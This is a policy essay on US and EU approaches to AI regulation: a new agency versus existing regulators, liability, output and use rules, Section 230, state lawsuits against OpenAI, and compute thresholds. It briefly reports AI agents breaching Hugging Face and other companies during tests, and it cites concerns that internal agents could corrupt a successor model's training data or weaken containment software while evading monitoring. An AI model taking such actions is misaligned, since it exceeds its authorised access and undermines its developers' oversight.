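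In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape. He said the licence was for much more powerful future systems, not the models that existed then.

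Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring advance government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports. By June 2026 he was urging Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject mandatory approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. That September he called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking ability, so he was opposing mandatory approval just as his company's models became much more dangerous. Neither his earlier support for licensing nor his later opposition is good evidence about whether it would work.

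### The argument in five premises

These proposals differ in strength, but the case for a new agency generally depends on five claims:

1. Companies lack sufficient incentive to prevent some of the harms their AI systems cause.
2. Existing agencies leave gaps.
3. Remedies after the fact come too late for some harms.
4. Expertise in AI is scarce, so the government should pool it.
5. A new agency would do better than the alternatives.

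The first three premises show only that the government should act before harm occurs, so a person could accept them and still not want a new agency. Congress could act by writing duties into a statute and assigning them to an existing regulator.

### Incentives, liability and insurance

Korinek applies the Midas argument to companies as well as software, since market forces push companies to pursue profit at the expense of other things people value. The largest dangers may be the most neglected. Kolt (2024) observes that well-documented harms, such as racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, have attracted significant resources, while risks to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions have attracted far fewer.

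Sceptics can reply that liability already gives companies a reason to be careful. A developer that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them, and its insurer will charge more if its safety work is poor. Liability also doesn't require officials to understand the technology better than the developer does.

This works well until the damages exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can buy a safeguard for $100 million. If the safeguard cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points, it saves the developer an average of $200 million in damages, and the developer should buy it.

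Suppose instead that the safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It is then worth $1 billion to society, ten times what it costs. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so the safeguard saves it only $50 million on average, and the developer is financially better off taking the risk. Insurance would correct this only if some insurer could pay out $1 trillion.

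Scherer anticipated part of the problem. His agency would keep a fund to compensate people harmed by certified systems when all the companies responsible were insolvent. But the fund would give companies no added reason to guard against losses greater than their own assets.

Liability gives companies a fairly good incentive to prevent smaller harms that victims can trace, provided courts enforce it. The first premise is therefore true of some ordinary harms, but it is much stronger for catastrophes.

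### Gaps between existing agencies

Korinek tests the second premise by asking which agency's field a problem falls in. If a self-driving car crashes, NHTSA already has authority, and the Council would only lend it expertise. This example doesn't support creating a new regulator, and Korinek doesn't claim that it does.

He treats the effect of a social network's feed on mental health as a new field, where the Council would be in charge. The history of Instagram mostly supports him, because no federal agency was responsible for finding out how the app affected teenagers.

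Korinek's remaining case is hypothetical. A social network shows stockbrokers gloomy content to lower their mood and thereby push down the stock market, and it profits in a way that the rules on market manipulation don't cover. The Council would investigate alongside the SEC. This is a weak argument for a new agency, because Congress could close the gap by amending securities law and leaving the SEC in charge.

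In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No federal agency sets rules for how a developer runs such a test, and criminal law is a poor substitute. Calo pointed out in 2014 that many criminal statutes require intent, but useful software often does things its operator did not expect. He gave the example of an artist's program that bought random items on Amazon. If it bought something illegal, prosecutors might have no way to charge the artist.

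Many people think existing law is enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The University of Florida's *Regulating AI systems* (2026) argues that AI differs from earlier automated systems in degree but not in kind. The tax authorities began using computers to choose which returns to audit in 1962, and the algorithmic FICO credit score dates from 1989. A review by the Institute for Law & AI identified existing federal powers that the government could use to oversee AI. Some were ready for immediate use, and others needed new regulations but no new statute.

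Khan was right, and existing law covers a great deal. But earlier AI systems each did one job, so it was fairly clear which agency should oversee them. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes growing interest in regulating AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications. Tutt had raised the related problem that different agencies could regulate the same algorithm differently depending on whether it was in a car or a drone.

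Existing regulation has gaps even for software with a single use. Alex Engler, who opposes a central regulator for such software, lists several in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* (2023). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can't directly enforce discrimination law against a company that develops and sells a biased hiring system, and companies that sell algorithmic credit scores fall outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress could fix both by giving existing agencies more power. To fix the Hugging Face problem that way, it would first have to choose an agency to take charge of AI development.

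### Acting before the harm

Korinek writes that when a social network contributes to riots and deaths, correcting the system afterwards can't undo the loss of life. Courts were also slow to act on the harms attributed to Meta's platforms. Scherer writes that a jury in an injury case focuses on the product features that caused that harm, so it may never consider the technology's wider risks or its benefits. Lawyers also choose the cases most likely to pay, which may not involve the most dangerous systems.

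But a rule written early may be wrong. Scherer concedes that researchers may learn which kinds of AI are harmful only by developing them further and even letting the public use them. By the time a rule takes effect, the product it covers may be obsolete. Engler cites a 2009 Government Accountability Office study, which found that the 16 federal rules it examined took an average of four years to complete. At that pace, officials who started a rule when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would have finished in late 2026, and the rule might still have described the chatbots of 2022.

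Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, designed a digital agency to avoid this. In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), he argues that industrial-era regulators told companies in detail how to operate, which worked because industry changed slowly. His agency would use codes of conduct that it could revise, in the following steps:

1. The agency chooses a problem, sets a deadline and publishes its evidence along with possible remedies.
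2. A group of experts from industry, civil society and government drafts a code.
3. The agency approves the draft or edits it line by line, and can then enforce it.
4. An advisory group follows the results and looks for new problems, which start the process again.

Wheeler compares this with FINRA, an industry body that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, and with a similar body that writes standards to prevent power blackouts. Mobile phone companies also regularly revise their technical standards, from 1G to 5G, though those standards cover whether devices work together, not how companies treat people.

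A firm deadline would help. Ofcom's codes took more than a year to take effect, and they tended to become lists of measures. Unless Congress created a special procedure, an American code would probably also have to go through the public notice and comment process that slows other binding rules. Another limitation is that Wheeler's agency begins with evidence of bad behaviour. That is reasonable for scams and invasions of privacy, where people can suffer some harm before the code is ready and still benefit from it. It is much less reassuring for risks where the first clear evidence might be a disaster.

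Some early duties don't depend on officials predicting how the technology will develop. Congress could require developers to test for dangerous abilities, report serious accidents and let auditors in. The agency could then update the tests as models changed. Korinek's impact assessments would work similarly.

Whether the third premise justifies acting early therefore depends on the harm. A late remedy would be nearly worthless after an engineered pandemic. It would still be worth having for someone whose loan application was wrongly rejected, though the delay would be unfair, and in that case waiting may also produce a better rule.

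### Where to put the experts

Calo described how NHTSA had to ask NASA for help because it lacked the specialists to investigate a suspected fault in Toyotas. Drivers had reported that their cars accelerated without warning, and some experts suspected the software. NASA's engineers cleared the electronics in 2011, but Calo doubted that agencies could keep borrowing experts from NASA. Legislators also made mistakes, as when Nevada's first law on driverless cars, from 2011, defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance. The state had to replace the definition.

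Tutt expected one agency to attract better people than ten agencies or fifty states competing for them. Korinek thought leading researchers might join the Council if it offered them a real chance of making progress on AI control. Paying them would still be difficult. Scherer noted that when a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn high pay in the private sector, and that experts on today's AI may struggle to judge tomorrow's. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed addressing the shortage by having governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators.

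Engler objects that officials also need to know the field in which people use the software. To judge a hiring system, they must understand employment law and how employers choose between candidates. Usually a person and a program share the decision, so a central AI regulator would constantly overlap with the agency that regulates the person. The AI regulator's workload would also grow as companies automated more decisions, while the older agencies' work would shrink.

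He would instead give existing agencies two new powers. They could demand data, code and models from companies whose software affects their field. They could also write binding rules for a type of software after showing three things:

- It can put at risk people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services.
- It affects a large number of people (Engler suggests perhaps 500,000) or more than a quarter of a particular group, such as an occupation.
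- It affects a process the agency already regulates.

Engler admits that these agencies would still be short of skilled staff. He suggests more funding, better hiring programmes and a central pool of expertise they could all use.

For the software Engler has in mind, this is a better plan than a central regulator. But his criteria concern decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a mortgage. They would not cover a frontier model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. He also accepts that a new agency deserves consideration for data privacy and online platforms.

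The fourth premise is true but gives little support to the case for a new agency. The government needs a central group of people who understand frontier models, and it already has a small one in CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI could share its knowledge with NHTSA or the EEOC without regulating anyone, much as Calo's commission would have.

### A new agency or stronger old ones

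The best argument for a new regulator concerns motivation more than expertise. Tutt takes it from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, then both law professors, who made the case for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but were mainly concerned with keeping banks profitable, while the FTC wanted to protect borrowers but lacked the authority. Bar-Gill and Warren concluded that one agency should have both the authority and the motivation.

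Tutt expects the same problem with AI, because each safety agency will have authority over a small share of the algorithms and little interest in the rest. Wheeler similarly argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (2023) that separate decisions by agencies in their own sectors don't add up to a national policy. He notes that the FTC's principal statute dates from 1914.

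At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She said existing regulators had authority in their fields, so the country shouldn't slow down regulation of the risks it already faced. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators were under-resourced and lacked many of the powers they needed. Both were right, and the lack of money and powers is a reason for Congress to act, but it could do so by strengthening existing regulators rather than creating a new agency.

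Her worry about delay is also justified. A licensing system would need an agency, criteria for who must apply and standards for judging models, all of which would take "months, if not years to establish", according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. The consumer finance bureau opened quickly, a year after Congress created it in July 2010, partly because it took over staff and powers from existing agencies. Even so, its main rules on mortgage lending took effect only in January 2014. An AI agency could save time by starting with CAISI's staff and its agreements with developers, but it would probably still need several years to write its most important rules.

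Some common objections to a new agency apply only to licensing. Wheeler supports an agency but warns that licences protect the companies that already have them, because a new competitor must win over officials as well as customers. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying one frontier model could hold back progress across the whole economy. These are serious objections to requiring approval for every model, but weak ones to Korinek's Council, which could audit companies without licensing them. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that, even without licensing, oversight could turn into box-ticking and distract from enforcing existing laws.

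Engler acknowledges that his alternative depends on slow rulemaking, that it reacts to new kinds of software only after they appear, and that changes of president often interrupt the work. It is still the better choice for hiring, lending and similar uses of AI, because agencies with experience in those fields already exist, courts can compensate many of the victims, and a mistake in one rule would not affect the whole industry.

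The case for a central regulator is strongest for catastrophic risks from frontier models, and it rests mainly on the second and third premises. A remedy after a catastrophe would be of little use, and no existing regulator is responsible for what happens while a company is developing a model. The first premise adds to the case, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Congress would not need to create an entirely new organisation. It could give CAISI the power to demand information and order a company to fix a danger, which would avoid some of the delay in building an agency from nothing. But it would have to decide whether the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, would be motivated enough to use those powers.

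## Regulating outputs and uses

Some people who want AI regulated think the law should cover what an AI system says or does and what people use it for, but not how companies build or train models, so they would give no agency power over that work. This view has shaped recent federal proposals. Like the White House framework, the House discussion draft of June 2026 would limit state laws on how companies build AI. It would freeze those laws for three years but let states keep regulating the use of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft departs from this view by also placing federal duties on large developers.

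### Two different targets

A rule on outputs forbids particular content, such as a fake nude image of a real person or instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever the reason for producing it.

A rule on uses covers an activity such as hiring, lending or medicine, and it can apply to an output that is unobjectionable in itself, such as a job applicant's score of 62 out of 100. If the program that produced the score marks women down because they are women, and the employer rejects everyone who scores below 65, the employer has probably broken discrimination law.

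People often say "regulate uses, not models" without making clear whether they mean rules on uses or rules on outputs. Officials enforce a use rule by examining decisions, such as an employer's or a bank's, but to enforce an output rule they have to judge content. Use rules leave out much of what people do with chatbots. They can cover a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because medicine is a regulated activity, but not a teenager who talks to ChatGPT about suicide, because that conversation isn't part of one.

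### The case for leaving models alone

In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued against a California bill on frontier models by comparing AI to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so he thought the law should regulate those products and not the motor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point that year in the essay "AI safety is not a model property". A model that writes a polite email asking someone to open an attachment has no information about whether the attachment is an invoice or a virus. Only someone who knows how the sender will use the email can tell whether it is dangerous.

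In 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the Senate for rules on specific uses of AI instead of "regulating the technology itself". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, has lobbied for the same approach.

Harm is also easier to see when a system is in use. If a hiring program passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, women's success rate is 60% of men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign of discrimination. An investigator can make this comparison without knowing anything about neural networks.

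Existing statutes cover many such cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, makes the same point as Lina Khan: "No law has an AI exemption".

Defenders add that use rules spare small developers, who can train and share a model without hiring lawyers. This is true of a researcher who publishes a model, but less true of a start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model, because the start-up has to answer for a model it did not train and may not be able to examine.

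Rules on how AI is used can also be hard to enforce when companies decide for themselves whether the rules apply. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely on automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law.

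### Too many outputs to inspect

In July 2025 OpenAI said that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. A reviewer who checked one answer a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so checking a day's answers would take more than five million reviewers. Software could check them instead, but a filter that was wrong once in 10,000 answers would make 250,000 mistakes a day.

Facebook's users can report a post that alarms them, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and someone who wanted instructions for a weapon won't report them. That person could also split a dangerous question into many harmless-looking ones, none of which would break a rule on its own.

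A regulator could realistically send a chatbot thousands of test questions and measure how often it fails. But the regulator would then need to set an acceptable failure rate for the whole system, which is different from making individual answers unlawful.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The First Amendment restricts output rules much more than use rules. A law that singles out speech for its content usually survives in court only if it serves a compelling interest by the narrowest practical means. Fraud, defamation, true threats and a few other categories of speech have less protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-altered election material because it violated the First Amendment. A ban on discriminatory hiring software raises far fewer First Amendment problems, because it regulates what an employer does.

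People made California's election videos, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's own answers count as speech. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that they do, and that protecting them is clearly better than letting the government decide which outputs an AI may give. Barthold works for TechFreedom, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation. The worry about government control is reasonable, since officials who could ban misleading answers about vaccines could also ban unwelcome ones about the president.

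Families suing AI companies have tried to avoid the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose teenage son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot argued that it was a defectively designed product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that treating the output as a product lets plaintiffs bypass speech law and rely on the standards of care that manufacturers must meet. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question.

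A court may answer the question in another case, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

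Even if courts decide that answers are speech, some output rules should survive. A narrow ban on detailed instructions for making a nerve agent would have a much better chance than a general ban on misinformation.

### Section 230 and text a model writes

Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects a platform from claims over information that "another information content provider" supplied. Whether it covers a chatbot depends on who provided the words. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) points out that neither the user who writes the prompt nor the chatbot is the sole speaker.

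Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not protect chatbots. In a remark reprinted in Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, he said a company loses the protection if it has "contributed to the creation or development of the content". Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court argument, according to GZERO Media. A company might reply that its chatbot only remixes what other people wrote, but the Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail when a plaintiff can prove that a false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

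Two rulings by the same judge on 24 March 2026 show how much authorship matters under Section 230. Both cases concerned scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth*, the complaint was that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed the case under Section 230. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, notes that the investors in *Bouck* lost anyway in June, because their claim that Meta had made false statements to sell shares brought the case under a federal statute that bars such suits under state law.

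A Munich court reached a similar view of authorship under German law. It treated Google's AI summaries, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams, as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*.

AI companies seem to have little confidence in the Section 230 defence. Character.AI had not raised it when Fortune (2025) reported on the case against the company. The law is unsettled, but most signs suggest the section doesn't protect them. Congress could settle the matter by amending Section 230, as Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023. It can't change the First Amendment by statute, so speech law is the more lasting obstacle to output rules.

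### From single posts to design

Lawmakers regulating platforms faced the same problem of volume and moved away from judging individual posts. Chandak (2026), in *Can we have a platform regulation without AI regulation?*, explains that Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to have systems that reduce illegal content and to consider how their algorithms and design add to the risk. The Act does not require them to remove every illegal post.

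American courts have moved in the same direction. Weeks after the March 2026 verdicts against Meta, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not block the state's claims about Instagram's design, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. In August a federal appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed early.

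That month a federal judge also refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for children. He reasoned that the feeds mostly reflect users' interests and so do not express the platforms' views. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that features which generate new content could lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. The warning is sounder about Section 230 than about the First Amendment. The judge denied the feeds First Amendment protection because they passed on other people's posts, and that reasoning fits poorly with a chatbot that writes its own answers.

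For chatbots, design rules could cover age checks, reminders to take a break, and features that imitate affection or encourage dependence, without listing forbidden sentences. But much of a chatbot's design is in the model. Instagram can turn off autoplay by changing its app, whereas the flattery in OpenAI's update came from training. A strict rule against flattery would therefore affect how companies train models, which this approach was supposed to leave alone.

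Older platform laws also do not always cover chatbots. Chandak found that the Online Safety Act covers Character.AI, because its users share the characters they create, but does not cover a standalone chatbot whose answers only one person sees. The EU has applied its platform law to ChatGPT, but classifies it as a search engine.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

The biggest American test of existing law began on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

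The states' central claim is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe despite knowing of serious risks. They cite answers that encouraged suicide, assisted violence, fed delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They say OpenAI also created a false appearance of safety by promising to devote more computing power to safety research, which it did not do, and by claiming 12+ and 13+ age ratings for its app. The states also claim that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

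This theory avoids several of the obstacles above. OpenAI's statements about its product are its own, so Section 230 doesn't cover them, and the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. The states also don't have to rest their whole case on proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, is broader. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land. Texas brought its own consumer protection suit nine days after the eight states filed theirs.

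A company can avoid another deception claim by promising less. A chatbot could show a frank warning on its first screen and still give the same dangerous advice. The states are therefore asking for changes to ChatGPT as well as money.

OpenAI replied that the average teenager spends under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. These figures are very little help in assessing the worst allegations, which concern the few users in crisis. The company also said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", which is a fair criticism of lawsuits as regulation. Together with Florida's case, the suits raise many of the same questions in nine states' courts, none of which can bind OpenAI's competitors.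 According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, the company is likely to argue in court that its outputs are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

Some of the states' requests go well beyond outputs. Besides fines of $10,000 per violation, Arkansas wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). It also wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows they will act in line with human values, but there is no agreed test for that. A county judge who granted these requests would be doing the work of a licensing agency without its staff.

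### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by its use. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted systems by purpose. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing.

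A company that sells a high-risk hiring tool must assess and reduce its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee it. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 7% if it uses a banned practice.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
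|---|---|
| First banned practices | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The last three dates come from an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. The ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It took effect about four months after the amendment became law. The duties for hiring tools will begin more than three years after the Act did, partly because the technical standards behind them were not ready. Those standards have to set out in detail how accurate a hiring tool should be and how to measure it, while legislators can describe a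 fake nude in a sentence. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works against apps run from outside the EU.

The Act also shows the limits of regulating AI by purpose alone. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify, so EU legislators added separate duties for such models while negotiating the law.

### Harm before release and harm too large to repay

Rules on outputs and uses come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which involved an unreleased model. Soon afterward, Anthropic admitted that its own models had breached three companies during security tests.

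Hacking law may not easily fill this gap. In August a federal appeals court found that under the main federal statute a person, not an AI agent, does the accessing, and Techdirt's *Negligence stories* notes that it can be hard to work out which person. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI that month, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and Iowa's October lawsuit has a separate count on testing agents. But consumer law mainly protects people who buy or use a product, and Hugging Face neither bought nor used the unreleased model.

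The House draft defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. A regulator that waits for an unlawful output will often be too late to prevent harm on that scale. Killing people with an engineered virus is already a crime, and a rule against giving instructions for making one would let a regulator punish the developer too. But neither penalty would undo the deaths, and a developer can't pay out more than it owns. If anyone can download the model, the developer may never see the conversation in which it gives the instructions.

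## Regulating development

Under proposals to regulate development, a company's legal duties would begin when it trains a frontier model or uses one internally, even if the public never gets access to it. Those duties could be as light as reporting accidents to an agency or as heavy as getting permission before training starts.

### What can go wrong before release

A trained model is a computer file. A model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied the file could run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could shut down its own service, but neither the developer nor a court could reliably recover every copy. Security rules therefore have to apply as soon as the file is worth stealing, which may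 be months before release.

Accidents can also happen before release, as in the Hugging Face breach, but the danger may be greatest when a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't trust it to develop its successor. AI agents in the data centre could corrupt the successor's training data or leave gaps in the software meant to contain it. Patel thinks monitoring that can't catch a user getting help with a biological weapon can't be relied on to catch those agents either.

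This argument is convincing about monitoring but less so about a model's own refusals. Some of a public model's millions of users will try hundreds of wordings to get forbidden help, while a company's engineers have little reason to trick a model they use internally. A model could therefore be safe enough for careful internal use but not for release.

Patel also expects companies to hold back more of their best models, because preparing safeguards, apps and legal work for a release delays the next model. If this prediction is right, rules that apply only once a model is released will increasingly miss the most capable systems.

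### Measuring a model by its training

Most drafters have used a compute threshold to decide which models a law covers, because a company must plan and pay for its training computation before anyone can test the model. The standard estimate of that computation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

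The table compares two hypothetical models that each have a trillion parameters and train on the same text. The dense model uses every parameter for each token, while the sparse model, known as a mixture of experts, uses a tenth of them.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Sparse | 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |

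The sparse model would need more than eight times as much text to reach the threshold, though it may be nearly as capable as the dense one. DeepSeek-V3, a sparse Chinese model from December 2024, had 671 billion parameters but activated only 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

A lower threshold would cover more of these models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold would cover both models in the table but still not DeepSeek-V3.

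Compute has other weaknesses as a measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train would take only 1.5 × 10^25 two years later, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. A specialised biology model could also be dangerous at a much smaller scale.

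A model's ability also depends on more than the computation used to train it. Some models do better when they use more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. A small model can also learn from the answers of a larger one. The House discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) towards its 10^26 threshold. It does not mention the computation that went into a larger model whose answers were used to train a smaller one.

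A compute threshold does have the advantage of exempting small developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million, so no university laboratory will cross that threshold by accident.

A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models officials should examine first, but a poor way to judge which ones are dangerous. It also needs regular revision. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold and designate models below it. Under the House draft, the director of CAISI could only recommend a new definition to Congress. Lawmakers could also set duties at several levels instead of one, as the FRONTIER Act would.

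### Covering companies instead of models

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply duties to a company based on its characteristics, such as its spending on AI research and development. For example, a law might cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year, regardless of which models it trains or how.

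Entity-based regulation suits many of the risks in development, because a company protects all its models with much the same security staff, and the same managers decide how carefully to run tests. An entity-based rule would also cover the sparse model in the table if a large company built it. There is a precedent in banking law, under which regulators supervise a large bank as a whole as well as its individual loans.

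The main objection to a spending test is that a company can be dangerous without being large. If methods keep improving, a firm that spends $200 million may eventually build what once cost a billion, and a spending test would miss it just as a compute threshold would. Companies could also move research into affiliates or argue about which salaries count as AI research. The test would probably include some firms whose AI work is harmless, such as a retailer that spends heavily on predicting demand. Officials would still need a way to choose which of a company's models to test.

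Obernolte and Trahan's draft combines the two approaches. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. The heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue.

Spending is a better measure than revenue for deciding which companies count as frontier developers. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, at $32 billion before it had released a product. A well-funded company that sold nothing could train an enormous model and use it to build a better one without having any of the duties the draft imposes on frontier developers. The draft presumably uses revenue in order to spare start-ups, but a start-up that can afford such a training run does not need the exemption.

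### California's veto and the state laws that followed

California came close to adopting a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, the bill that Andrew Ng criticised, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

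Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was right that size is an unreliable sign of danger, but that is a reason to add a second test for small models while still regulating large ones. His point about high-risk settings makes less sense for the dangers of development, because a stolen model is a problem even if its developer planned to use it only for writing advertisements.

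A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but requires much less of developers. A company above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using their models internally. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and employees who report serious dangers are protected from retaliation.

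New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws on the most powerful models all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

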